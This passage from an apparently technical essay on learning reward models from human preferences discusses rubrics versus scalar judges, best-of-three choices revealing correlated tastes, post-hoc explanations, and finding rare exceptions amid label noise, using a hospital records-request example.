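Statistical query bounds don't cover the step where a language model reads a pair and proposes a criterion, because that step uses individual examples. But the model can only propose criteria based on concepts it already has, and reading one pair is unlikely to suggest a parity of five unrelated circumstances. The learned rubrics nearly matched the human ones overall, so most distinctions in this benchmark probably weren't hard in the statistical query sense. More likely, the scalar model had relevant concepts but gave them too little weight.

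Other comparisons are less favourable to rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* claims only to be competitive with dedicated reward models on general benchmarks. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a four-billion-parameter judge averaged 56.5% on RewardBench 2 without rubrics and 51.3% with generated ones. *Open Rubric System* (2026), however, reports that some scalar models fell from over 90% on easy pairs to below 50% on hard ones, while its own rubric method was steadier.

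Generated rubrics seem especially weak on specialised knowledge. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), models that wrote rubrics for medical questions captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria that people had included. Showing the models human rubrics for similar questions helped. A hospital could supply its own policy in the same way, provided the policy is written down.

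Reward models that reason before scoring can also break a judgement into steps. But if training rewards only the final choice, the model has to find the right steps itself. The parity experiments suggest that such training works when the model already writes correct steps some of the time, and fails when it almost never does. RM-R1's low score doesn't show which case applies to human judgements, because the benchmark was designed to include misleading pairs and RM-R1 is much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B.

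### Choosing the best of three

Asking people to choose the best of three answers instead of two solves a different problem, that of learning how preferences for different answers are correlated across a population. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that the values people assign to answers follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that the correlations can be identified from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise choices, however many are collected.

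Suppose two replies to a sad message are blunt and one is gentle, and people value all three equally on average. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50, whether or not people who like one blunt reply tend to like the other. If tastes for the three replies are independent, each reply is the favourite of a third of people. If tastes for the two blunt replies have a correlation of 0.8, the gentle reply is the favourite of about 43% and each blunt reply of about 29%. A few hundred choices among all three replies would distinguish these two cases.

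This is a limit on information, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Best-of-three choices are still final verdicts, so they don't shorten the search for a parity, but they can help a reward model predict what else a person will like. Pairwise choices could provide the same information if the developer recorded which annotator made each one and people's tastes stayed fixed, since a person's choices between all three pairs reveal their favourite.

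### Judgements people can't explain

In the parity experiments, a program generated the steps, so they were correct apart from any noise the researchers added, but people may not know what their judgements depend on. Someone might be sure that one joke is cruel and another affectionate, and explain that the first was "disrespectful". If they call a joke disrespectful exactly when they find it cruel, the explanation only restates the verdict. A reward model given this label during training could use it to predict the verdict perfectly. For a new, unlabelled joke, the model would have to work out whether the joke was disrespectful, which is as hard as the original problem.

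Explanations that people make up after a decision can also point to the wrong features. In the hospital example, random irrelevant comments did little damage because they were spread over 95 circumstances. If staff instead explained every refusal by citing the same plausible but irrelevant circumstance, that circumstance would be mentioned most often, and a learner that relied on the comments might discard the five that matter.

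A developer could check for both failures by testing whether the reward model can predict each stated step in new cases, and whether the steps together predict the verdict. The label "disrespectful" would fail the first test, and the hospital staff's excuse would fail the second. But the tests have to include enough exceptional cases.

### Finding the exceptions

More examples of exceptions can help even without explanations, but someone has to find them. Sun and colleagues automate part of the search by selecting comparisons that their system gets wrong or decides by a narrow margin. A language model then writes answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one in some important way. This method can reveal only weaknesses that the language model can generate examples of.

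Label errors make exceptions to a learned default harder to find. Suppose a reward model's default is wrong in 0.5% of cases, and 20% of labels are wrong at random. Out of 100,000 cases, the model disagrees with the label in about 20,300, but only 400 of those are real exceptions. The developer could get a new label for each disagreement, keep the cases where the new label also differs from the model's answer, and repeat this twice. That takes about 25,700 extra labels and leaves around 360 cases, more than half of them real exceptions. Someone reading these cases might notice that most concern medical records. However, relabelling won't remove a mistake that annotators share.

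Collecting more cases about medical records makes the exceptions less rare, but the learner still has to find the five relevant circumstances. People who can't explain their verdicts can still help with that by judging designed cases. The developer starts with one request for records and writes 100 variants, each changing a single circumstance. If the rule is a parity, the verdict changes for exactly the five variants that alter a relevant circumstance. If 25 people judge each version, the resulting labels, about 2,500 in total, would probably identify all five circumstances despite a 20% error rate.

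Philosophers use the method of comparing two cases that differ in one feature. It works well for a parity because changing a relevant feature always changes the answer, whatever the other features are. In realistic cases, it may be difficult to change one feature without altering others. The method also misses any relevant feature that nobody thinks to vary.
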